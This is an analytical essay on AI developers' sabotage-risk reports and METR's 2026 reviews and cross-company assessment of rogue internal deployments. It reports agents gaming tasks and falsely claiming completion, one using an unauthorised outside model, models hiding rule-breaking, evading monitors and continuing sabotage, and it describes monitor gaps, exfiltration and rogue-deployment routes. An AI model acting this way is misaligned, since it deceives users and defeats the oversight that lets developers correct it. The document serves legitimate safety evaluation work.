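Anthropic had little direct evidence on whether the model would be equally unlikely to attempt harm in these settings. In both reports, it based its view that Claude would behave no differently at a rival or in a government on "a few very lightweight assessments". In the tests of Opus 4.6, Claude models tended to view Anthropic and its leaders more favourably than they viewed other frontier developers, though not to a degree that suggested sabotage.

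Internal and external use differ most on whether a sabotage attempt would succeed. Anthropic had no monitoring aimed at sabotage for outside users of Opus 4.6. It relied on users and independent researchers to report strange behaviour, and on the chance that a customer's staff would notice incriminating reasoning or clumsy actions. For governments, it lowered its rating for monitoring from moderate to weak. It also raised a new concern that an adversary might tamper with the model's training so that it behaved badly only when triggered. Anthropic knew little about how governments used Claude, so it struggled to build tests realistic enough to be confident of catching this.

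In the pilot, Anthropic acknowledged that API customers could connect Claude to whatever they liked without telling the company or the model what Claude's actions would affect. It said this was not a major factor in its decision to give outside use less attention. That may be so, but Anthropic still gave the lower ranking to the setting it could see less of. The ranking may be right, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement of how often things go wrong in each setting.

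The government pathway also depends on how heavily governments rely on Claude, which can change even if Claude doesn't. One of Anthropic's conditions for applying the Opus 4.6 analysis to later models is that no major government relies on Claude so heavily that Claude could strongly influence high-stakes decisions. Anthropic sees little of how governments use Claude, so it might learn rather late that this condition no longer held.

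No pathway covers hospitals, power companies or the firms whose software many other organizations depend on. Anthropic again relies on its list of pathways being representative, but whether the list is representative of a power company depends mostly on the model's goals and the company's own precautions.

### METR's review of the pilot

Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft, sample data from its alignment tests, a draft of its own internal review and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 was below the capability threshold. METR also had the company complete a checklist of assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. METR then wanted to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to check whether theirs matched, but managed to interview only one. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

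The checklist turned up a problem with one of Anthropic's claims. Anthropic first told METR that training had put only negligible pressure on Opus 4's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. If training discourages a model from writing down harmful thoughts, the absence of such thoughts is weaker evidence of good intentions. Anthropic revised the relevant parts of the report, and it had reduced this kind of pressure in the newer Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. It credits METR with speeding up some of the changes.

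METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main disagreement was about reasoning that the model doesn't write out. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not hide complicated plans, but METR thought that simple misaligned reasoning could be almost instinctive, so the model wouldn't need to write it down. The model might also recognise a test without saying so and behave better during it. METR also objected that Anthropic hadn't explained how it decided that sabotaging research or poisoning data would be complex. Without the right precautions, existing models might be able to do either.

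METR also agreed with the low rating for each of the nine pathways, including the two outside Anthropic, for which it listed no specific objections. But it described its overall agreement inconsistently. In one sentence, it said that the risk from "internal usage of Opus 4" was very low, and elsewhere in the review it stated the conclusion without limiting it to internal use. A reader who saw only one of these sentences could get a different idea of what METR had endorsed.

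An earlier draft of METR's review identified six significant issues and 17 minor ones in Anthropic's report. The published review lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response to the draft. Bowman and colleagues say that working with METR and the internal reviewers led them to revise their threat models substantially. They largely agreed with both reviews but did not accept every criticism, and they chose to publish without waiting for full consensus.

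### METR's two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report

In 2026, METR received the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its risk report, a draft of the internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) has two editions, one on the text of 11 February and one on a revision that Anthropic sent on 3 March. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, though METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor.

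METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said its confidence came partly from Opus 4.6 having been in public use for weeks without a major incident. External use adds to the risk, but here it also provided evidence that the risk was low. A developer that only uses a model internally doesn't have this evidence.

METR was much less satisfied with the argument than with the conclusion. It said it was "uncertain" about the third claim, that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. The model could probably tell that many of the tests were artificial, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how this affected its behaviour. In METR's own trials, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs on one set of long software tasks. Such cheating is much less serious than deliberate scheming, but METR took it as a sign that worse behaviour might have gone unnoticed.

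METR also wanted better evidence of what the model could do. In the staff survey, five of the 16 people first said that Opus 4.6 could already stand in for an entry-level researcher or probably would be able to within three months. They changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR worried that they might have felt pressure to do so. METR's preliminary results also suggested that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade a monitor when its written reasoning was switched off, which made Anthropic's fourth claim seem less certain.

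METR accepted the list of eight pathways as representative and did not object to the removal of leaks. It fully agreed with the low ratings for five pathways and "mostly" agreed with the other three: diffuse sandbagging, poisoned training data and decision sabotage in governments. For all three, its reservation was that Anthropic relied on alignment tests that METR thought were not sensitive enough. This matters more in the case of governments, because the monitoring there is weak and Anthropic can't improve it on its own.

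METR also questioned Anthropic's argument that if some text were causing misbehaviour and spreading among hundreds of copies of Claude, a person would probably notice it eventually. METR accepted this argument for copies used inside Anthropic, but not for those used elsewhere. It wrote that the company had "assumed away" the possibility that misbehaviour might spread among customers' agents first and then reach Anthropic, though it called the issue minor. An analysis that treats internal and external use separately could easily miss this route because it involves both.

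METR's more serious objection was that Anthropic's conditions for reusing the analysis included one on governments but none on rival AI developers that used Claude at scale. METR wanted a condition on rivals, like the one in the pilot, because a rival with weaker safeguards might give Claude more opportunities for sabotage than Anthropic did.

After Anthropic's revision, METR withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones, including the one about misbehaviour spreading outside. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic paid too little attention to causes of misalignment other than reinforcement learning. With that issue withdrawn, METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the first claim. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March text. METR still found no condition about rival developers in that text, so the low rating could keep covering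 similar models after a competitor had begun to use them at scale with weaker safeguards.

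## Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5: external use left out, then brought back

In April 2026, two months after its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic left both external pathways out of its analysis of a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. In June it restored them for Claude Mythos 5, a model with similar abilities that the public could use as Fable 5. Both assessments rated the risk "very low". Because the models were so alike, comparing the two documents is close to directly comparing a narrow scope with a wide one.

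The two assessments differed in scope because the models were released differently. Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic did not offer it to the public. Instead, it gave selected customers access through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could fix flaws before attackers learned to exploit them. By June, Anthropic believed its filters were strong enough for a general release.

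### What the April report assessed

Anthropic kept the six Opus 4.6 pathways that begin inside the company: two kinds of sabotage of safety research, backdoors in code, poisoned training data, escape to an outside server, and rogue copies on the company's own computers. It also narrowed the definition of harm. Under the February definition for Opus 4.6, an innocent mistake at a critical moment could count, but the April report excludes "honest mistakes" along with deliberate misuse. Unintended damage still counts if it results from misaligned behaviour, such as getting round a security rule to finish a task.

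Anthropic assessed how likely a harmful attempt was and, separately, how likely it was to succeed. It then applied both judgements to each pathway, expressing them in words rather than numbers.

To judge how likely attempts were, Anthropic started from its experience with earlier models, none of which had shown signs of a hidden goal while in wide use. It gave this experience less weight than before because the jump in ability since Opus 4.6 was larger than previous jumps. The one worrying pattern it found in Mythos Preview was that the model occasionally ignored instructions and ordinary norms to get past a technical obstacle. According to the company's automated monitoring, the model also lied about this or tried to make it harder to notice, but in fewer than one response in 500,000.

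Anthropic saw no hidden goal behind this behaviour, but the model could have concealed one, or the tests could have missed it. Anthropic thought concealment unlikely because Mythos Preview was not good enough at keeping secrets. On gaps in the tests, it noted that it had also studied real work from an internal trial period, which probably included opportunities for every pathway in the report. It concluded with moderate confidence that the model would not attempt any of them.

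In judging the chance of success, Anthropic relied heavily on an automated monitor that reads records of what Claude agents have done inside the company and flags suspicious ones. A second stage discards 95% of the flags and gives a researcher about 30 summaries a week. When Anthropic added five records of staged attacks to a day's traffic, the second stage picked out four. The first stage flagged two real incidents in which Mythos Preview had mistakenly deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the second stage did not pass on either.

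The monitor works after the fact, so it helps most when staff can undo the damage or when the model tries more than once. Anthropic expected that a model that attacked at all would do so repeatedly, and supported this with a calculation. Suppose a model has *n* good opportunities and takes each one independently with probability *p*. The chance of exactly one attack is highest when *p* = 1/*n*, where it is about 37% for large *n*. That leaves about a 63% chance that the model attacks never or at least twice.

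This is less reassuring than it looks, because models that never attack account for 37 of those 63 percentage points. Among models that do attack at this rate, about 58% attack only once. Anthropic adds that a model is unlikely to have exactly this rate, but that helps only if the true rate is higher, because at lower rates an even larger share of the models that attack do so only once. Whatever the rate, the argument works only if someone is watching, and the automated monitor covers Anthropic's own agents.

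Anthropic judged the risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", even though it considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far. Elsewhere, it explained this by comparing the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, object that a client chooses to climb, whereas the people who depend on AI systems are more like passengers on a plane. The objection is especially relevant to external use, since many of the people a customer's agent could harm won't know the agent is being used.

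Three days after publication, Anthropic narrowed one of the report's claims. It had originally written that it had an achievable path to keeping risks low, but revised this to claim only a path to significant improvement on the failures already identified in Mythos Preview. It did not change the sentence on external use.

### The customers Anthropic left out

Anthropic explained the omission in one sentence, writing that the lack of general access made the external pathways less risky, "to the extent that we do not consider them in this report". This assumes that a small group of customers brings only a small risk, but whether it does depends on who the customers are.

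The two missing pathways concern major governments and AI developers able to train frontier models. The passage gives neither the customers' names nor their number, and the number alone would not show whether they included governments or developers of this kind. In its June launch post, Anthropic described the Glasswing customers as cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure. That description does not rule out rivals, because some companies that provide such infrastructure also train AI models, and in February Anthropic had expected some frontier developers to make substantial use of Opus 4.6.

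The case for leaving out governments was better. The government pathway requires a government to rely on the model for its own decisions. Anthropic ran Project Glasswing in collaboration with the US government and consulted it about widening access, but a government can help decide who gets a model without relying on it in that way. A handful of customers had had Mythos Preview for only a few weeks, and such reliance would probably take longer to develop.

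In the invented example earlier, the chance that a customer would give an agent access to important software fell from 20% to 1% when the release was limited. Project Glasswing made such access more likely, because Anthropic chose software infrastructure providers and gave them the model to work on the important software they maintain. A misaligned model could report most of the flaws it found but withhold a few, or propose a repair that introduced a new flaw. Restoring the two missing pathways would not have covered this risk.

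These customers were security specialists, who would be more likely than most people to notice a bad repair. Keeping the group small also let Anthropic see more of how customers used the model, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay on the later release. So selecting customers this way may have both raised the exposure and lowered the chance of success. Anthropic's sentence covers only the breadth of access, so a reader can't judge which effect was larger.

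The argument also depends on access staying limited. Verma and Tkeshelashvili warn that unauthorised users could gain access to Mythos and cause a loss of control, intentionally or not. The security measures in the April report are not designed to stop states with advanced hacking abilities, or employees who already have access to the systems that run the model. The report's definition of harm excludes misuse by people who steal a model. But a stolen copy could also misbehave on its own, and Anthropic's monitor would not detect it.

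Anthropic again cited the small number of customers when discussing how misalignment might spread. Text that triggers bad behaviour could pass from agent to agent on the open internet, where there is less monitoring. METR had criticised the first Opus 4.6 report for assuming this would not happen. In April, Anthropic addressed the possibility and judged the risk low for Mythos Preview, partly because the model was "not very widely deployed". It added that any misbehaviour that spread back into the company would face the usual internal safeguards.

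Excluding external use was therefore reasonable for governments, questionable for rival developers, and irrelevant for infrastructure. The exclusion probably made little difference to the April verdict, because few customers had the model, and only for a short time. Anthropic could have strengthened its case with a paragraph saying whether any of these customers trained frontier models and what permissions they could give Mythos Preview.

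### One model under two names

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a single set of weights in two forms. Fable 5 was for everyone, and Mythos 5 was for Glasswing customers, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Fable 5 had classifiers for dangerous topics. When one flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user received a notice. Anthropic estimated this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions.

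Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models brought back the pathways for rival developers and governments because Fable 5 was on general release. Anthropic had done the same for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which it released between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. Outsiders could thus predict the rule Anthropic was following, which was to include the two external pathways when it released a model to the public.

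The rule also meant that in April no single document covered the sabotage risk from all of Anthropic's models. Opus 4.6 was still on general release, and the external pathways in its own report still applied. To judge the overall risk, a reader would have had to combine the February and April reports, without guidance on how to add one "very low" risk to another.

General release gives rare behavior many more chances to occur. If Fable 5 deceived its users about its shortcuts in one response in 500,000, the highest rate consistent with Anthropic's April figure, a billion responses would contain 2,000 such cases. Most would probably be trivial, because only a few users will give an agent access to anything that could contribute to a catastrophe.

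### How Anthropic rated the restored pathways

Fable 5's behaviour is a mixture of Mythos 5's and Opus 4.8's, because Opus 4.8 takes over some requests. Anthropic had already discussed Opus 4.8 in an earlier card, so in this card it assessed external use by looking at what Mythos 5 added. Anthropic concluded that the differences between the two models did not significantly increase the risk from either external pathway.

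The table puts Anthropic's April ratings for the six internal pathways beside its June ratings for the two external ones.

| Pathway | Rated in | Model unlikely to try | Monitoring and related checks | Other reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | April | Moderate | Weak | Staff check the model's work: moderate; training rewards good work on similar tasks: weak |
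| Targeted sabotage of safety research | April | Moderate | Moderate | Staff check the model's work: weak |
| Code backdoors for later models | April | Moderate | Moderate | Other security: moderate |
| Poisoned training data | April | Moderate | Weak | Better safeguards in future: weak |
| Self-exfiltration | April | Moderate | Weak | Limited harm after an escape: moderate; security around the weights: weak |
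| Persistent rogue internal deployment | April | Weak for starting one, moderate for using it harmfully | Weak | Staff would notice the computing power used: weak |
| Research sabotage at other AI developers | June | Moderate | Weak | Limited use by rivals: moderate |
| Decision sabotage in major governments | June | Moderate | Weak | Limited and cautious use: moderate |

The external pathways' labels are no worse than the internal ones', and rather better than those for poisoned training data. But the labels measure reassurance rather than risk, and "weak" monitoring means different things in different rows. Inside the company, it can mean an automated system that reads agents' records and sometimes misses things. For outside customers, it still means relying mostly on the customers' own staff to notice incriminating reasoning or clumsy actions.

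Incriminating reasoning may also have become harder to notice. Mythos 5's reasoning was denser than that of earlier models and used more jargon. Technical errors had exposed a small fraction of it to the scoring process in training, which could have taught the model to leave some things out. Anthropic's researchers can study the reasoning at length, but a customer's engineer waiting for a program to run may not read it at all.

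Anthropic said that Mythos 5 was unlikely to have consistent goals of committing sabotage at another AI developer. It said the model might occasionally attempt sabotage in unusual circumstances, but probably not when the best opportunities arose. Anthropic also claimed that the model would behave the same way at a rival company, again relying on "a few very lightweight assessments", the phrase it had used for Opus 4 and Opus 4.6.

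In one outside test relevant to this pathway, testers started Mythos 5 partway through a task whose earlier steps had begun to sabotage research, and the model continued the sabotage more often than earlier models had. Anthropic did not consider this actively dangerous, because the testers had written those earlier steps. Verma and Tkeshelashvili take a similar result for Mythos Preview more seriously, since most of the continued sabotage was covert. A model that only continues sabotage is much less worrying than one that starts it. But a customer may have several models working on one project, so Claude could inherit work that another agent has already corrupted.

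For governments, Anthropic considered the risk that a misaligned model might exploit weaknesses in critical systems or distort the information that reaches officials. It found no goals in Mythos 5 that would lead to either. It repeated its February warning about hidden triggers planted by an adversary, though it had seen no successful attack of this kind. It again relied on governments being cautious about a technology not known for its reliability. That reassurance will weaken if the models become more reliable.

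Anthropic's assessment of external use concentrated on the public version. It gave no separate ratings for the selected customers who used Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, even though they again had the most powerful version and some of the most important software.

### The safeguard against AI research

Anthropic had rated limited use by rival developers as weak reassurance for Opus 4.6, but as moderate reassurance for Fable 5. It cited its terms of service, which already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, and a new safeguard that made Fable 5 less useful for such work, including building the systems that train large models and designing AI chips. Anthropic said the safeguard should not affect the vast majority of AI research.

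*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* quotes the card's original text on the safeguard in full. In this first version, Fable 5 would answer a flagged request itself, but less effectively, and users would not know. Anthropic could weaken the answers by changing the instructions the model received, adjusting its internal signals or adding a small set of retrained weights. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The launch post listed the topics that the other classifiers covered but did not mention this safeguard.

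*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a backlash that began within hours. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. He argued that the frontier would still advance, but with more power in one company's hands. By the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, while developers using the API get a refusal with a reason. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals.

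Secrecy may have made the safeguard harder to evade. People who try to get past a filter often make many small changes to a request and check whether it is still blocked, which is much harder when the safeguard is hidden. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* makes this argument but asks why, if secrecy works so well, Anthropic didn't use it against cyberattacks. Secrecy also prevented users from reporting mistaken flags, because they couldn't see them. The essay reports that several safety researchers said they were reluctant to use Fable 5 because they couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard.

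The secret version would also have undermined Anthropic's argument about sabotage, which relies on customers noticing when Claude behaves inexplicably. If engineers at a rival developer knew that Anthropic might be weakening some answers on purpose, they could mistake real sabotage by the model for company policy. A visible handover to Opus 4.8 mostly avoids this problem, but Anthropic's list of revisions shows no change to the "moderate" rating when the visible version replaced the secret one.

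Even the visible version gives only partial protection against sabotage. It reduces exposure if rivals stop using Claude for frontier development. If they accept the handover and carry on, Opus 4.8 could sabotage their work instead, and Anthropic's tests found it about as well aligned as Mythos 5. The safeguard also doesn't target safety research, so if the classifier works as Anthropic intends, Fable 5 can still help with much of it. Sabotage of a rival's safety experiments could do the same kind of harm as the first two internal pathways.

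Anthropic introduced the safeguard mainly because it worried that Claude would speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable protections. Even a perfectly obedient model could contribute to that outcome by doing good work for a careless customer. External use could lead to catastrophe this way without any sabotage, so neither the six pathways nor the eight include this risk. The alignment verdict doesn't reflect it either, except where the safeguard counts as reassurance about a different risk.

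### Why the verdict stayed the same

For about two weeks, the June card gave two different ratings of alignment risk. Its summary said the risk remained "low", while the detailed assessment in section 2.4 said "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". Adding two pathways had not moved the rating up a step, but someone who read only the summary might have thought it had. Anthropic corrected the summary to match section 2.4 in the 25 June edition of its *System Card* (2026).

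Anthropic gave the same rating in June as in April, though the June rating covered slightly more. In April it rated the risk from Mythos Preview's actions, and in June it rated the risk from "our models". It had added two pathways and, at least in its wording, other models.

The added risk may have been small, as Anthropic believed. Mythos 5 was only slightly more capable than Mythos Preview, and it did worse on SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a harmful task in secret. Anthropic had already made Opus 4.8 available to the public without significantly raising its estimate of the risk. METR had also largely accepted the low ratings for the same two pathways for Opus 4.6. If a customer's use turned out to be dangerous, Anthropic could cut off access, as it showed when it temporarily suspended both new models after the launch.

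This evidence supports fairly well the claim that replacing Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 changed little. It supports much more weakly the claim that external use as a whole adds little, because the card mostly compares one release with the one before it. Small increases can add up under this method. Five successive 15% increases would roughly double the risk, even if nobody called any one of them significant.

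The label "very low" may instead have been too broad to show a small increase in risk, but that doesn't explain why Anthropic didn't mention one. In April, it had reported an increase without changing the label. In June, it could have done the same by writing "higher than for Mythos Preview", but it chose to write that Mythos 5 did not increase the overall risk significantly. Anthropic could also change the label, as it did when it raised the rating to "low" in a later company-wide report.

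Limited evidence is a larger part of why Anthropic's estimate for external use did not change. To change it, Anthropic would have needed to learn something about how Claude behaves at rival developers or in governments, but its monitoring there was weak and its tests were very light. If Mythos 5 behaved somewhat worse in a ministry than in Anthropic's offices, neither the monitoring nor the tests would be likely to reveal it. The finding that nothing had changed is therefore weak evidence about Claude's behavior in those settings.

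The best evidence from April also depended on the narrower scope. Anthropic had argued that real work from inside the company probably included opportunities for every pathway in the report, which was plausible when all six began there. But that work would include few opportunities to sabotage a rival's experiments or mislead a government minister. The evidence in the June card is limited in a similar way. Mythos 5 showed more signs of recognising tests than earlier models did. Anthropic took some comfort from tests in its own codebases, which the model seemed to have trouble telling from real use, but it had no comparable tests from a rival or a government.

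The most likely explanation therefore combines the first and the third. Fable 5 probably added little to the risk that Opus 4.8 already posed, and Anthropic had too little evidence to say how large that earlier risk was. Anthropic may soon be able to learn more, because since June it has kept customers' traffic with these models for 30 days, for safety purposes only. It says it will use the records to catch attackers and reduce mistaken flags, but it could also search them for sabotage by the models.

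## METR's 2026 assessment of four companies: internal use only

METR reviewed some of the reports Anthropic wrote on Claude, but it also carried out its own assessment of four companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers only the AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a rogue deployment, in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge or permission, and how well such a deployment could withstand the company's security and monitoring.

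METR concluded that the agents "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The first conclusion is about whether the agents could start such deployments, not how often they would.

### Why METR assessed companies

A system card or sabotage report normally covers one model, often around the time of its release. METR designed its assessment to cover a company and to be repeated at intervals, regardless of model releases.

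One reason is that much of the risk depends on more than the model. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) points out that tests of a model's abilities and character can't measure opportunity, which depends on how secure the company's systems are. Two companies could run the same model and face different risks because one watches its agents more closely.

Timing is another reason. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a misaligned model might start a rogue deployment or poison its successor long before its release. Testers who first see the finished version would be too late. (Apollo Research is an organisation that tests models for scheming, meaning covert action against their developers.)

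Assessing each company as a whole also let METR ask what all the agents inside it might do during the same four weeks. In April, by contrast, readers of Anthropic's reports had to combine one document on Opus 4.6 with another on Mythos Preview. But a company-based assessment goes out of date as the company changes its models, tools and permissions. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

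### What the companies provided

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chain of thought (their unedited written reasoning). Each also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR collected some of this information through a detailed questionnaire.

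METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information could appear in the public report. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so most of the individual answers remain unknown. However, Charnock and colleagues report that an Anthropic employee told METR the company's main defence against reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without properly doing the task, was to make its training environments harder to exploit. METR also found that some companies tracked their internal use of computing power more thoroughly than others.

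The companies also differed in how they protected their models' weights. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI required a second person to approve access. Google DeepMind planned such a rule, but it was unclear whether the rule was in force by May, and Meta had no such protection that 80,000 Hours knew of.

The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. Any of them could have left the exercise silently at any point before approving its information for release, so a reader can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. The companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned these redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions, and says that nothing else important to those conclusions is missing. METR also left out some unflattering claims that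 it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

METR acknowledges that it needs good relations with the companies and that this affected its decisions. These pressures all favour the companies, so they give more reason to doubt the reassuring half of METR's verdict than the worrying half.

### Motive: cheating on hard tasks

METR's three headings correspond roughly to the earlier formula for a pathway's risk. The agents were already working inside the companies, so exposure was certain. Motive affects the chance that an agent attempts something harmful, while means and opportunity together affect the chance that it succeeds.

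METR assessed motive mainly from what agents had done, using incidents from system cards, the companies' private disclosures and its own tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) plots these incidents by overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted, for example by breaking out of a sandbox) and deceptiveness (what the agent did to avoid detection). METR gave little weight to benchmarks of bad tendencies or to staged demonstrations of misalignment, the kind of evidence it had found unconvincing in Anthropic's reports.

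Agents routinely deceived people or overreached to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. On one programming task that METR had made hard, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts, 80,000 Hours reports. Companies usually report much lower rates because most tasks are easier. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task 29% of the time, up from 7% for the previous model, according to OpenAI's system card.

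Opus 4.6 was instructed to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account that had no credit left. It reasoned that the scoring would check only the output, so it searched online for a free AI model and used that instead. This incident is particularly relevant to rogue deployments because an agent that behaves this way might also take extra computing power when its own allowance runs out.

Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. A passing motive, such as wanting to finish today's task, may be enough for an agent to start a small rogue deployment, but it would probably need a lasting goal to defend one for weeks. Anthropic had made a similar distinction for Opus 4.6.

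METR based its reassurance on a different claim, that agents lacked the *means* to make a rogue deployment highly robust. This would be true even of an agent with the worst intentions. METR's conclusion therefore depends less than Anthropic's did on alignment tests that a model might recognise, and more on limits in the agents' abilities, which developers are trying hard to improve.

### Means: good engineers and poor conspirators

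METR based its assessment on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, public information and the companies' accounts of how they used agents. Agents' performance depended greatly on the type of work. They completed projects that would take a human expert days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as in finding security flaws or making a program faster. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR developed with the research institute Epoch AI, agents must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code, and they could complete some tasks that would take a person weeks.

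The models did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. 80,000 Hours cites a case where Opus 4.7, a slightly later model, was told to make as much money as possible with $5,000, internet access and four days. It made nothing in four runs. An agent can improve a program by trying many small changes and keeping those that work, but it can't safely experiment this way while hiding from investigators.

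METR also tested the models' strategic judgement more directly. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic wrote 16 effective strategies for defeating the company's monitoring and 16 ineffective ones. Anthropic's best internal models were close to chance at telling the two groups apart, and inventing a good strategy should be harder than recognising one.

This test used only 32 strategies, though, so it could miss a modest ability. A model that was right 60% of the time would get about 19 correct on average, and a model that was guessing would do at least that well nearly one time in five. The stronger evidence is that agents made obvious mistakes when they tried to act covertly, such as giving justifications that made no sense.

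### Opportunity: monitors that mostly work

The most advanced models at all four companies still needed to reason in ordinary language when a task was hard. To check this, METR tested the models on four benchmarks without written reasoning and obtained information about their architecture, which showed that none of them could do long chains of reasoning silently. The companies also said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning should therefore have a good chance of noticing a plot. In separate METR research that Charnock and colleagues cite, access to the reasoning raised monitors' average catch rate from 52% to 80%.

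The monitors companies were using had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. METR learned most about this at Anthropic, where its researcher David Rein spent three weeks acting as a malicious Claude. He found gaps in what the monitors covered and could disable or fool them with modest effort. Anthropic fixed at least one of the problems within a day.

Rein had an advantage over the models because he could plan in private, whereas they had to do most of their planning in text that a monitor could read. METR says the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been able to read his notes and brainstorming. Rein thought that Anthropic might well miss any particular rogue action, but that a model would need many actions to achieve anything significant. He expected the company to catch the model within days, or weeks at most. By then the model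 might have made preparations for later sabotage, though staff could probably find and undo most of them.

The evidence on monitoring was uneven across the four companies. At one, Rein tested only part of the monitoring system, and Charnock and colleagues note that METR's account does not mention any test of whether staff would act properly on a warning. For the other three, METR had to rely more on what the companies told it.

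Some of the evidence may also be out of date. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI's Astra is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning. It is also better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. If this trend continues, a future assessor won't be able to assume that a monitor can read most of an agent's plans.

### Small and robust rogue deployments

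At any of the four companies, an agent could plausibly have taken about as much computing power as the employee it worked for could use. It could then have set up machines to run other agents without casual observers noticing. At Anthropic, the unmonitored computing power might have been enough to run roughly one copy of an existing frontier model.

An agent would have found it much harder to expand or protect this foothold. It would have had to spread to other machines, keep its access and coordinate its copies without a serious mistake, all while keeping the company's billing records, network logs and transcripts consistent with its cover story. METR concluded that agents could not hide a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

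Both limits depend on the company already being suspicious and making a serious effort. They are less reassuring about a small deployment that nobody has thought to look for, which is why the quality of everyday monitoring matters so much.

In its April report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic had also been less confident that the model would not start a rogue deployment than that it would not use one harmfully. The two assessments are not fully independent, because much of METR's information about Anthropic's systems came from Anthropic. Anthropic's report covered six pathways, but only at Anthropic. METR's contribution was to examine this one pathway at four companies.

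### What the question leaves out

METR assessed misaligned agents inside AI companies, so its verdict does not cover deliberate misuse by employees or by people who steal a model. It also does not cover anything agents do for customers.

An agent could also weaken human control indirectly while doing its assigned job. It might skew safety experiments, give its successor a harmful goal or distort the advice that managers rely on, all on authorised computers and with staff aware that it was running. Several of Anthropic's pathways describe such an agent, but METR's definition of a rogue deployment excludes it, so METR's verdict does not address it. Rogue deployments are easier to investigate because they use computing power that somebody can trace, while slightly worse research may leave nothing to find. But an agent that weakens control indirectly could be just as dangerous.

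There is still a good case for looking only at internal use. Anthropic made part of this case in 2025, when it said it expected its models to get many of their most powerful permissions inside the company first, close to large amounts of computing power. Developers also use their newest models before outsiders do, sometimes before outsiders know the models exist.

Internal use is also easier to check. A developer can show an evaluator its agents' permissions, its monitors and its records of what the agents did, but it usually can't show how a customer has set up the same model. Charnock and colleagues give a similar reason for starting with internal use, along with the urgency of the risk and the success of early trials. METR says the breadth of its analysis and depth of its access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. It could hardly have done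 the same if the assessment had covered thousands of customers' networks.

How easy internal use is to check has no bearing on how large the risk is elsewhere. When used at a software company, Fable 5 might have the same tendency to cheat that Opus 4.6 had in METR's tests. The company may also have weaker defences than an AI company. 80,000 Hours says that most people who use agents at technology companies let them act with the user's full permissions and without asking first, and AI companies may be more careful. METR's limit on robust deployments depends on an active investigation by people who understand AI agents, and few customers could carry one out.

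The strongest argument for the narrow scope is that only the developer's own agents can normally reach its weights and training systems. This justifies examining internal use first and in most detail, but METR's verdict still doesn't cover all the risk from these four companies' models.

### Evaluators with employee-like access

Rein's three weeks at Anthropic are the first example of what Charnock and colleagues call an embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar work. The evaluators usually work in the developer's offices. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, carried out the second embedded assessment when they investigated the July breach of Hugging Face.

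The paper, published in September 2026, sets out seven questions that evaluators and developers need to settle beforehand. The first is what the evaluators should examine, and the paper recommends starting with three areas of internal use.

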